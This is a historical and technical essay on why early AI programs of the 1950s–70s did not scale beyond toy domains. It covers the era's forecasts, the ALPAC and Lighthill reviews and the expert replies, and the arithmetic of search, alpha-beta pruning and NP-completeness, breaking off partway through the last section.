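# Why early AI did not scale beyond toy domains: the explanations of the 1970s and how they have held up

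## Early forecasts and the programs behind them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as proving theorems, playing games and understanding language. It became a research field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Over the next fifteen years a few small groups in the United States, most of them funded by the military, wrote programs that proved theorems in logic, played checkers and chess, and answered typed questions on narrow subjects. Several founders predicted that machines would soon match people at nearly everything. By the early 1970s the first of their deadlines had passed, and programs that worked well on small problems were failing on larger ones. Researchers and critics have argued about the reasons ever since.

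### Search, heuristics and toy domains

Most of the early programs worked by search, trying sequences of steps and checking whether one reached the goal. In a simple example, three blocks, A, B and C, sit side by side on a table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The program may move one block at a time, onto another block or onto the table, as long as nothing is on top of the block being moved or the block it will sit on. Each block can go onto either of the other two, so there are six possible first moves. Each first move leaves three possible second moves, making eighteen two-move sequences. Only one builds the tower, by moving B onto C and then A onto B. A program with no other guidance may have to try all eighteen. With ten blocks on the table, it would have ninety possible first moves. Researchers call the average number of choices at each step the branching factor.

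A heuristic is a rule or estimate that guides search toward promising steps, usually without guaranteeing success. A sensible heuristic for the tower is to move a block only to its final place, and only once everything beneath that place is right. Under this rule the program has one permitted first move and one permitted second move, so it has no need to search. But if A starts on top of C, with B beside them, the rule permits no move at all. B belongs on C, which A is covering, and A belongs on B, which is not yet in place. To build the tower, the program would have to put A on the table temporarily, which the rule forbids.

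The table of blocks is a toy domain, a problem area small and tidy enough for a program to handle, as are puzzles and board games. It is also a microworld when researchers use it as a deliberately simplified model of part of the world, to study reasoning or language before moving to something larger. This "blocks world" became the best-known microworld. It leaves out friction, weight and ownership, so a program can stack the blocks without knowing about any of them.

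### What the programs did

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw built the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs in symbolic logic by trial and error, guided by heuristics. Newell and Simon first described it in a June 1956 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, and one of its proofs was better than the book's. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that a program by Hao Wang had proved all 52 in under five minutes without heuristics. The Logic Theorist's 38 proofs were therefore weak evidence that hard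 problems called for heuristics of this kind.

The General Problem Solver, which Newell and Simon described in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958), was meant to solve many kinds of problems. Its method, means-ends analysis, compares the current situation with the goal and picks an action that would reduce the difference. If something prevents that action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal. The program solved the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which both groups must cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank, and other problems of about that difficulty. It did worse on larger problems, and by 1962 Newell was conceding that most of the questions about how to organize such programs remained at least partly unsolved.

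The field's most convincing early success was in checkers. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program that looked some moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach and used the scores to choose its move. It could not examine every possibility. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long report for *Fortune*, put the number of choices in a game at 10<sup>40</sup>. Samuel added two learning routines, one that stored past positions with their outcomes and one that adjusted the scoring. The program eventually beat Samuel consistently and also beat a former Connecticut champion.

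Early programs did worse at chess than at checkers. In 1956 a Los Alamos program played legal but poor chess on a six-by-six board, well enough to beat a beginner. A year later Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 played two passable amateur games on a full board. Newell, Shaw and Simon followed with a more elaborate program in 1958, and in October 1960 it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Dreyfus attributed the difference from checkers to the number of moves and replies in chess, which is so large that a program must discard most of them unexamined at every stage. Samuel also thought chess vastly more complex, but he told Burck in an interview that nobody had yet put enough time or thought into it.

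Programs that handled blocks came toward the end of the 1960s. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, which held typed conversations about simulated blocks and moved them on request. At the Stanford Research Institute, a wheeled robot called Shakey planned its way around rooms containing large blocks and ramps. Shakey owed its fame to a *Life* magazine article, *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), which described it fetching a ramp, rolling up it and pushing a block off a platform. That account is unreliable. Muehlhauser (2016) collected the objections to it in a study of old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Bert Raphael, one of the Shakey project's leaders, said the team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach, and a later historian wrote that the robot could barely manage a straight corridor.

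### The forecasts

On 14 November 1957 Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The text, Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), contains the field's most famous forecasts. Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition", would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would by then consist of "computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". He also claimed, without giving a date, that in "a visible future" the range of problems that machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

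Simon gave reasons, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints at length. Computers had so far dealt with well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure. Most decisions at work are not like that. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, works with words and has no formula for a good policy. Heuristic programs seemed to let computers take on such problems, and Simon could point to the Logic Theorist, a program that told two printed characters apart, a computer that designed small electric motors and another that composed music. He also warned that successful examples were "still very few".

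The speech drew heavy criticism from psychologists and mathematicians, among them Richard Bellman, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount. When the forecast had three years left to run, Simon told Burck that he stood by it. The chess prediction came true thirty years late, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Herbert Gelernter, whose geometry program proved theorems from school textbooks, made a shorter-range forecast in 1960. He wrote that hardly an expert would deny that machines would be proving "interesting theorems in number theory three years hence". Dreyfus noted in 1965 that nothing of the sort had happened. He also noted that the geometry program's most admired result, a supposedly new proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, goes back to Pappus, around 300 AD.

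The sentence that critics most often hold against Simon predicted that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Writers commonly date it to his *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. Simon was discussing the division of labor, and expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving, and in face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had machines of fully human ability in mind. This context qualifies the forecast about jobs more than the one about technology. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes another passage from 1960, in which Simon predicted that the technical means to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" would exist in "much less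 than 25 years".

Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, was nearly as confident. He wrote on the second page of *Computation* (1967), a textbook on the theory of computing machines, that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". It is fairer to hold him to this forecast than to a more extravagant one that circulates widely, in which Darrach quoted him as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and in the 1990s called it made up. He recalled believing at the time that success might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing that range before 1981.

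Darrach also reported that Minsky's colleagues asked for fifteen years instead. A 1972 survey is better evidence of what the field at large believed, and it shows that the founders' timetable was a minority view, at least by then. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the subject, about 27 percent expected computers to show adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, 32 percent in twenty to fifty years, and 42 percent in more than fifty.

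### Why the programs failed, and why people expected otherwise

Writers on this period often conflate the question of why programs that worked in toy domains failed on larger problems with the question of why able researchers expected them to succeed. A 1982 passage from *Fortune*, quoted in Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (the current edition of Muehlhauser's study), is an example. *Fortune* blamed a "first-step fallacy", the belief that anyone with a simple program that works is already on the way to a useful thinking machine. It added that researchers who tried the next step ran into the combinatorial explosion, the exponential or faster growth in possibilities as a problem gets larger. The fallacy would explain the researchers' optimism. The explosion is a property of certain problems, so it would have stopped the programs whatever anyone had hoped.

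Mathematics, test runs and close study of particular programs bear on the technical question. The human question depends on what people knew and believed at the time, and the record offers several partial answers. Some of the first researchers thought that whoever understood great chess play would understand intelligence, so progress on one game looked like progress on everything. Many expected science to work out how people think within a few years. Quick early results also misled them. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quotes on machine translation, recalled that the first year's work had solved a great many problems and left only a "few", but that those few were the hard ones.

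It is easy to judge these early forecasts too harshly. *AI prediction case study 1*, an analysis of the plans for the Dartmouth workshop, warns that hindsight makes past events look inevitable and the people involved look foolish for not foreseeing them. These forecasters were also not unusually bad by the standards of their subject. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. The most common forecast was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

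Still, some experts did not share this optimism. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant at Dartmouth, suggested in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer from any that existed. At the same event John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, listened to Minsky's bets on what computers would eventually do and asked how long he would have to wait. Muehlhauser guesses that an outsider who had studied the field for more than forty hours would have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce than with Simon and Minsky. He is aware that he is guessing with hindsight, but the guess does rest on doubts that people published at the time.

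### Two meanings of "scaling"

The complaint that early AI "did not scale" can also be misread, because the word has changed its meaning. In the 1970s, scaling up meant extending a method that worked on small problems to larger or more varied ones. The computer designer Danny Hillis, who arrived at MIT's AI laboratory as a student in 1974, recalled that the field had invented powerful methods, but applying them to "larger, more complicated problems didn't seem to work". The memoir of Newell in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997) likewise describes him turning, after the first programs, to the limitations that impeded their "extension" into a general theory of the mind.

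Today "scaling" usually means adding computing power, data or model size to improve performance. Senator (2026) uses the word in both this sense and the older one in *Implications for AI Research*, a comparison of past and present booms. Senator writes that early logic-based AI "could not scale to or represent the richness of real-world problems", where scaling is a result that researchers wanted and did not get. A few pages later, Senator considers whether general intelligence might come from "scaling up current techniques to larger and larger models", which is something researchers can do, with money, in the hope of getting that result.

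Whether more resources will extend a method's domain depends on the method and the problem. As early as 1961, Minsky said that the IBM 704 might conceivably prove as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory, though he doubted it. Better machines might have been all that the programs of the period needed, unless the obstacle lay in their methods, in which case bigger machines would have let them solve only slightly bigger toy problems.

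Six explanations for why early AI programs did not scale beyond toy domains recur in the literature. Some of them overlap. For instance, a program that lacks relevant knowledge has less to guide its search, so it runs into combinatorial explosion sooner.

- The combinatorial explosion, which James Lighthill's 1973 report to the British Science Research Council made notorious, multiplied the possibilities so fast that a search which coped with a small problem was hopeless on a large one.
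- Microworlds did not generalize, because the programs depended on simplifications that held only inside them.
- Programs lacked commonsense knowledge, so that, as Darrach quotes Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert, a machine needed a page of instructions to grasp that Mary, who had a little lamb, had not eaten it.
- The frame problem made it hard to state briefly, in logic, what an action leaves unchanged, and on a wider philosophical reading made it hard for a machine to tell which facts are relevant at all.
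- Computers had too little speed and memory to run otherwise adequate methods on problems of realistic size.
- Research practice was poor, in that researchers picked favorable examples, reported successes more readily than failures and described their programs in terms that flattered them.

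## Reviews and testimony: what experts blamed in the 1970s

Between 1966 and 1976, several people who had written early AI programs, or had reviewed such work for the governments funding it, explained in print what they thought had gone wrong. Most of them had a grant or a reputation at stake. Their explanations included the combinatorial explosion, missing knowledge and poor research practice, but they disagreed about which mattered most.

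### A warning from machine translation

The first official review covered machine translation, on which the US government had spent about $20 million in ten years. In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce, the Bell Labs director who had wondered how long he would have to wait for Minsky's predictions to come true. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), concluded that no machine had translated general scientific text without human help, and that none was likely to do so soon.

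The committee had measurements as well as opinions. In one test, people reading unedited machine translations of Russian physics documents were 21 percent slower and had 29 percent lower comprehension than people reading human translations. The committee also printed four recent systems' translations of a Russian article on space biology next to sentences from a 1954 demonstration. The older output was easier to read. The 1954 machine had worked on simple or selected text and produced sentences such as "TNT is produced from coal". One of the newer systems, given an ordinary article, translated the Russian for "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics".

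ALPAC called such early results "deceptively encouraging". In a statement printed with the report, Pierce wrote that miniature models of language had been "seriously deceptive in the past", because the real problems appear only above a certain size of grammar and dictionary. He was making the complaint about microworlds before the blocks world became famous. Victor Yngve, who worked on translation at MIT, wrote that the work had come up against a "semantic barrier", and that translation would be adequate only when a machine could understand what it was translating.

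Pierce's committee still wanted the government to fund scientific research on language using computers, without expecting useful translations from it. The committee was only partly responsible for turning funders against translation. Nelson (1967), who covered the report for *Science*, wrote that the sponsoring agencies had been growing more pessimistic and cutting their spending for four or five years.

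### Lighthill's survey

Britain's review covered the whole of AI. The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI grants and wanted an outsider's opinion. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician best known for his work on fluids. Lighthill described his survey as the view of "a lay person after two months spent looking through the literature" and talking and writing to researchers. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), a study based on Lighthill's papers, gives the total as thirty-nine full days. Lighthill finished in July 1972. The council published the survey the next year, with four replies, in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973).

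Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by its purpose. Category A, advanced automation, was meant to replace people in particular tasks, such as reading handwriting or working out the structure of a molecule. Category C was the use of computers to model the central nervous system, to contribute to psychology and neurobiology. The B in Category B stood for both "building robots" and "bridge", because Lighthill thought its main justification was what it could contribute to the other two. He used "robot" for any device or program that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, so he counted chess programs and SHRDLU as robots. He judged that automation and brain modeling had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. He thought robot building had done much worse, and without it he saw no reason to treat AI as a single subject.

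Lighthill was inclined "as a mathematician" to single out one general cause of the disappointments, the "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion". His version differs slightly from the one in the tower of blocks, where sequences of moves multiply with each step. He was thinking of the number of ways to group the items in a program's large store of knowledge. A thousand facts, for example, make almost half a million pairs, so on this view the store becomes harder to use as it grows.

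Lighthill saw the effects of the combinatorial explosion in many places. Programs that learned to recognize spoken words from examples seemed feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. He reported that the people most involved in theorem proving now said the explosion rapidly cancelled out any advantage from more powerful computers.

Lighthill also noticed that programs succeeded "when and only when" their programmers had put in substantial human knowledge about the particular problem. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer readings and relied on a very detailed study of how the readings relate to the structure. Chess programs had reached the standard of an English county club player, and masters beat them easily. He credited even this standard mostly to the people who had devised the formula for scoring positions.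 The computer contributed by looking a few moves ahead, quickly and reliably.

Together these observations make a stronger case against general-purpose AI than either does alone. A program with little knowledge has too many possibilities to search. Knowledge of one narrow subject can solve that problem, but a program meant for many subjects would need so much knowledge that the store would become unmanageable. Narrow programs should therefore succeed and general ones fail, which is roughly what Lighthill found. The argument is weakest in its claim about large stores of knowledge, which assumes that nobody would find a way to organize them so that a program could go straight to the relevant facts. Lighthill offered little evidence for that assumption beyond the failures so far.

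Some researchers told Lighthill that they had shared his pessimism until they read Winograd's thesis on SHRDLU, a recent program that seemed to count against his view, and he added a postscript about it. He admired the thesis and thought it would change how psychologists studied language. But he noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been "just sufficient" for a slow conversation about blocks on a table. He wrote that the combinatorial explosion would be a severe obstacle to extending the program to a much wider subject. To his credit, Lighthill addressed the best counterexample available, but his conclusion was still a prediction because nobody had yet tried the extension.

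The survey ends with Lighthill's forecasts for the next twenty-five years. He expected automation research to move closer to the industries that used it, and brain modeling to move closer to psychology and neurobiology. He expected robot building to disappoint, lose prestige and then lose funding, and AI to split apart. He reported that most people who studied the work thought it unrealistic to expect a general system that could learn and handle a large store of knowledge before the end of the century. Other scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence on a human scale was possible in the 1980s.

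His funding forecast is a poor test of his judgment, because he was advising the people who controlled the funding. According to an introduction to the archived edition, the survey caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and the council that lasted almost a decade.

### The published replies

Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at the University of Sussex, wrote the longest defense of category B. He said the B should stand for basic research, aimed at finding out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behavior, whether or not brains use them or they have industrial uses. Lighthill had speculated that men who build robots may be making up for being unable to give birth. Sutherland replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the work.

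Sutherland considered the combinatorial explosion Lighthill's only serious argument. He wrote that AI researchers had known about it for years and had developed heuristics because of it. Lighthill had objected that the intelligence in a heuristic comes from the programmer. Sutherland thought this missed the point, because the aim of basic research was precisely to discover how to express human knowledge in a form that a program can use. He called the claim that heuristics would fail once the store of knowledge became large "almost an act of faith".

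Sutherland was right that the claim was untested, but he conceded that "no solution is in sight" to the problem of getting a program to create its own heuristics. As long as people had to supply new heuristics for each new subject, a program could not extend its domain by itself, so Lighthill's objection was still partly valid.

Sutherland also gave a reason for building robots that bears on microworlds. When researchers describe a scene to a program in words or symbols, they have already done much of the work of seeing without noticing it, whereas a machine that takes its input from a camera has to do that work itself. Sutherland wrote that nobody had realized how messy most visual input is until people tried to build such a machine. Lines that should mark the edge of an object are missing, and lines appear where there is no edge. A program that reasons about perfectly described blocks never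 meets these problems, so its success is no evidence that it could cope with them.

Roger Needham, of Cambridge University's computer laboratory, basically agreed with Lighthill. But he asked whether any general principles govern the use of heuristics across different subjects, a question Lighthill had hardly discussed. If such principles exist, researchers in category B have something to study. Needham knew of one, a theorem by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bert Raphael about searches guided by estimates of the distance to the goal. He doubted that there were many more.

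Needham also thought that AI researchers took credit for other people's ideas. Sutherland had called it a recent insight that a program cannot finish analyzing a sentence's grammar before starting on its meaning. Needham had come across the idea in computational linguistics sixteen years earlier, and it was not new then. He called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a mixed bunch of activities, and recommended neither cutting off its funding nor giving it special access to money.

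Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who ran a theoretical psychology unit at Edinburgh, accepted Lighthill's criticisms of AI as technology. He disagreed with him about category C, where he thought Lighthill paid too much attention to the brain's hardware and too little to its software. He predicted that the most valuable AI programs would be those that expressed theories of how people think, because running such a program immediately exposes the theory's defects. He suspected that playing master chess, following a conversation at a cocktail party and reading an aunt's handwriting all depend on a single general skill, the ability to "integrate in a flash" a wide range of knowledge.

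This observation counts against Lighthill's argument more than Longuet-Higgins seems to have intended. People know a great deal and still quickly find what is relevant, so a large store of knowledge is not unmanageable in itself. The difficulty must lie in how programs organized their knowledge, or in the machines that ran them.

Donald Michie, who had founded Britain's longest-established AI group, at Edinburgh, had the most to lose. Lighthill had listed about fifty people whose work or comments had helped him, including McCarthy, Minsky, Nilsson, Raphael and Robinson. Michie's first complaint was that Lighthill had read these leading American researchers but had not asked for their opinions, although the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one. Lighthill also cited hardly any specific papers, so readers could not easily check the basis for his judgments. These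 are good reasons not to treat the survey as a record of expert opinion, but they do not affect its argument about the combinatorial explosion, which readers can judge without knowing whom Lighthill consulted.

Michie also complained that describing the field as "building robots" confused its equipment with its science. Aircraft engineers build wind tunnels to test ideas about how air flows, but nobody describes their subject as building wind tunnels. He argued that robots and chess programs were likewise equipment for testing a general theory of intelligence, though he admitted that the theory was still primitive.

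### Knowledge as a cure for the explosion

Michie and Lighthill disagreed less on the technical question than their quarrel suggests. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, a *Nature* article, Michie (1973) called the combinatorial explosion the "natural enemy" of the AI researcher and said that almost all of the researcher's craft consisted of ways to combat it. Lighthill feared that more knowledge would worsen the explosion, but Michie argued that the right knowledge would reduce it.

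He illustrated this with a puzzle of McCarthy's. Two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a checkerboard, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each of which covers two adjacent squares. A program that tries one arrangement after another has too many to get through, and a bigger board has far more. But every domino covers one black square and one white one, and the two missing corners are the same color. That leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other, so no arrangement can work. The same argument applies to a board with a hundred million squares on each side.

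DENDRAL showed the effect on a practical problem. For one compound in Michie's table, the atoms could be connected in 11,428,365 ways. The program reduced these to 22,366 by applying its knowledge of chemistry to the mass spectrometer readings. A separate measurement of the number of methyl groups in the molecule left only one.

But in both cases a person had supplied the decisive knowledge. Michie wanted programs that would find such facts and see their relevance without help, and he acknowledged that nobody had yet written a program that could invent a good way of representing a problem. He also considered the ability to generalize from particular cases central to intelligence, and called it the least well understood. Even so, he thought that complete, though primitive, working models of an intelligent system were "not very far off".

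John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, thought the main problem was representation. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* (1974), he objected that Lighthill had treated the combinatorial explosion as a fairly recent discovery. AI researchers had recognized it from the beginning, he wrote, and usually used "heuristic" to mean a device for reducing it. He considered it harder to find ways of representing knowledge of the world in a program. This was often difficult even when the subject was very limited and the researcher was willing to settle for a makeshift solution. He reported that most researchers thought they would have to make progress on representation before programs could acquire much knowledge for themselves.

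McCarthy's reply does not fully answer Lighthill, who complained that researchers had failed to recognize the *implications* of the combinatorial explosion. They could have known about the explosion and still underestimated it. McCarthy admitted that some of them had been "briefly over-optimistic" about what general-purpose heuristics could do for theorem proving.

McCarthy had a better case on chess. Lighthill thought that a program's skill lay in its formula for scoring positions, as the first people to write chess programs had. According to McCarthy, experience had shown that a program's mistakes usually came from failing to examine the right line of play, and less often from misjudging the position at the end of a line. Choosing what to examine therefore mattered more than scoring, and the newer programs often had simpler formulas than the old ones. McCarthy thought that programs would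 need to recognize general patterns on the board to play at master level. He had bet £250 that they would rise above the level of an experienced amateur by 1978.

McCarthy and Michie also disputed Lighthill's comparison of AI with conventional engineering. Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system, built with ordinary control methods, that landed large aircraft more reliably than pilots did. McCarthy replied that such a system has radio signals to guide it to a straight runway that is guaranteed to be clear, and that landing on an unmarked dirt strip that might have cows or potholes on it would require AI. Michie made the same point about the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon and back. It dealt with a world so simple and regular that a few equations described it. A trip to the tobacconist and back would be much harder for a machine, because the stairs may be blocked,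 the front door may be locked, and other unexpected things can happen along the way. Conventional engineers, like AI researchers, had succeeded by keeping to a tidy domain, but landing on a runway was useful in itself, whereas stacking simulated blocks was useful only if the method could be extended.

### Failed predictions and flattering names

McCarthy thought the failed forecasts came from researchers' confidence in general schemes, not just from wishful thinking. Every now and then, he wrote, a researcher invents such a scheme and believes it can handle any problem, provided someone supplies the knowledge a person would have. The General Problem Solver was one example, and PLANNER, the programming language behind SHRDLU, was another. In both cases the belief led to published predictions of what computers would achieve by certain dates, which might have come true if the inventors had been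 right about their schemes. McCarthy thought one of these schemes would probably prove adequate eventually, and asked their inventors to be more guarded in the meantime.

McCarthy also sharply criticized how his colleagues reported their work. He said much of AI suffered from the "look ma, no hands" disease. Someone would program a computer to do something no computer had done before and publish a paper announcing it, often without coherently explaining how the program worked. A newsletter for AI researchers, for instance, printed the scores of a computer chess tournament as though the programs were human players whose thoughts nobody could inspect. McCarthy wanted to know why a program had missed the right move and how a future program might recognize similar positions. Without such an analysis, readers could not tell whether a method that worked on a small problem would work on a larger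 one.

Drew McDermott took this criticism further in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), whose abstract places AI "on the border of crackpottery". McDermott attacked what he called wishful mnemonics, the habit of naming parts of a program after what the programmer hopes they will do. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces the central passage from a later paper by Melanie Mitchell. In it, McDermott argues that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood something.

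He applied the same test to stored knowledge. A program might contain a link stating that HAPPINESS is a STATE-OF-MIND. Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* retells the example and explains that the item called HAPPINESS contains nothing except its name. If the programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, the program works exactly as before, but the link looks much less like a piece of psychology.

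Renaming also shows that poor practice can explain only so much. A program does the same thing whatever its parts are called, so bad names cannot have caused it to fail on larger problems, though they can explain why its author and readers of the author's papers expected it to succeed. They may also have delayed the discovery of the real obstacle, since a program full of English words appears to have knowledge that it lacks. McDermott expected that people in other fields would turn out to have equally bad faults, and wrote that most AI workers were responsible people who produced good work despite the pitfalls.

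### How far to trust the witnesses

These were the views of a few prominent people. Michie's article in *Nature* also reports a broader sample of opinion, the 1972 poll on when human-level machines would arrive. The poll also asked whether intelligent machines might eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered that question called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Michie said little about how the respondents were chosen, and AI Impacts could not tell in its *Michie Survey* whether he had conducted the poll himself. The predicted dates also reveal little about what respondents thought was holding the machines back.

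*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) observed that the respondents do not seem especially optimistic, and that almost three quarters of their predictions had not been proved wrong more than forty years later. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), a separate study based on a survey of AI experts, described machines as "still remote" from intelligence comparable to human thought.

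Lighthill was less independent than he appeared. Agar shows that the Science Research Council gave him initial guidance, and that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. He would therefore probably have judged category B harshly whatever its results. Agar also found that Michie, in an earlier report to the council, had drawn a map of the field very similar to Lighthill's, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge between them marked with a question mark. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his categories, directly or indirectly, from Michie, who objected to them most.

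Lighthill's critics had their own interests. Sutherland and Michie both used their replies to ask for a PDP-10, the American computer on which most US researchers ran their programs. Agar lists a May 1973 letter to Flowers from Nilsson and ten others at American institutions. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of a June 1972 meeting of machine intelligence researchers that Michie attended, argues that threats to funding also influenced what the participants were willing to say about the social effects of their work.

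Professional habits may have shaped these explanations as much as money did. Lighthill, a mathematician, blamed a mathematical obstacle. McCarthy blamed the difficulty of representing knowledge, which was his own research problem, and the two schemes he singled out for failed predictions were other people's. Either could still be right, but this is a reason to give their rankings of the causes less weight than their descriptions of what happened.

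The experts largely agreed on what had happened. Lighthill wanted to break the field up and Michie wanted to expand it, yet both reported that programs did well when people had built in detailed knowledge of a subject, and that search without such knowledge failed as problems grew. McCarthy and Sutherland accepted this too. Because their interests differed so much, they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake for the same reason. Sutherland gave the most defensible answer of the period to the separate question of whether a program could ever use a very large store of knowledge: "one simply cannot know at this stage".

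## Mathematical arguments: how search and learning grow with problem size

Lighthill and his critics argued about the combinatorial explosion mostly in words, but part of their dispute can be checked with arithmetic and theorems. The mathematics supports Lighthill's view that undirected search is hopeless on large problems, even with much faster computers. It gives less support to the idea that the problems themselves were out of reach.

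### The size of a search tree

Suppose a program has b choices at every step, called its branching factor, and looks d steps ahead. As with the tower of blocks, the choices multiply from one step to the next, so there are b<sup>d</sup> sequences of d steps, which chess programmers call lines.

In chess b averages about 35, but 30 makes the arithmetic easier. If each player's turn counts as one step, there are 30<sup>6</sup>, or about 7.3 × 10<sup>8</sup>, lines of play six steps ahead and about 5.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> ten steps ahead. A computer that examined a million lines a second would need about twelve minutes to search six steps ahead and about nineteen years to search ten.

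A faster computer helps little. If there are b choices at each step, a computer k times as fast can look x steps further in the same time, where b<sup>x</sup> = k, so x = log k / log b. With b at 30, a thousandfold increase in speed adds about two steps, or one extra turn for each player. A game in which both players move forty times has about 10<sup>118</sup> possible lines, so no conceivable computer could search chess to the end this way.

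Reducing b helps far more. A heuristic that reliably narrowed 30 choices to 3 at each step would leave only 59,049 ten-step sequences. The thousandfold faster computer could then search six steps deeper instead of two, so extra speed helps a program more if it already has good heuristics. This is one reason the arithmetic cannot show whether the early programs mainly lacked knowledge or computing power.

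### Alpha-beta pruning

A heuristic that discards moves may discard the best one. By the late 1950s chess programmers had noticed that they could skip many lines of play without this risk. Suppose a program playing White has found a move that keeps the game level. It then considers a second move, and the first reply it examines wins White's queen without Black losing a piece in return. The program can reject the second move without examining Black's other 29 replies, because Black already has a good enough answer. This method, alpha-beta pruning, always chooses a move as good as the one a full search to the same depth would choose.

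The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. In the best case, it always tries the strongest move first. To look two steps ahead, it then examines all 30 replies to its first move but only one reply to each of the other 29, which makes 59 lines instead of 900. For any even d, the best case is 2b<sup>d/2</sup> − 1 lines, so the exponent falls from d to d/2.

| Steps ahead | All lines (b = 30) | Alpha-beta, best case |
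|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 59 |
| 4 | 810,000 | 1,799 |
| 6 | 7.3 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 53,999 |
| 8 | 6.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 1,619,999 |
| 10 | 5.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 48,599,999 |

If alpha-beta examines moves in the best order, the exponent is halved and the thousandfold faster computer gains about four steps. In the worst order, alpha-beta saves nothing. Simulations in the 1970s that gave the final positions random values found typical growth of around b<sup>0.72d</sup>, so the faster computer would gain about three steps. Later game programs ordered their moves well enough that their search trees were no more than 50 percent larger than the smallest possible tree.

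This was a large improvement, and it did not reduce the quality of play. But the number of lines to search still grew exponentially with the length of the game. Even in the best case, a forty-move game would leave about 10<sup>59</sup> lines, so a chess program had to stop searching early and estimate who was winning.

### NP-completeness

The formula b<sup>d</sup> applies to one method, trying the lines one after another. Another method might solve the same problem quickly. To show that the problems themselves were hard, researchers had to show that no quick method existed. In the early 1970s, theorists found a way to argue for this without proving it.

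Complexity theorists counted a method as quick if the number of steps it takes is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as n<sup>3</sup>. When n is 100, n<sup>3</sup> is a million, while 2<sup>n</sup> is more than 10<sup>30</sup>. Stephen Cook, of the University of Toronto, applied this standard to logic. A formula with n true-or-false variables has 2<sup>n</sup> possible assignments of values. It is easy to check whether one assignment makes the formula true, but the obvious way to find such an assignment is to try them all. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether such an assignment exists.

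In *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, Cook (1971) showed that a quick method for satisfiability would yield a quick method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. He imagined a simple computer checking a proposed solution and wrote a formula describing its whole run. Each variable represents a fact about the run, such as whether a certain square of the computer's tape holds a certain symbol at a certain moment, or whether the computer is then in a certain internal state. Further clauses ensure that each moment follows correctly from the one before and that the run ends in acceptance. The formula can be made true exactly when the original problem has a solution, and it is only polynomially longer than the problem.

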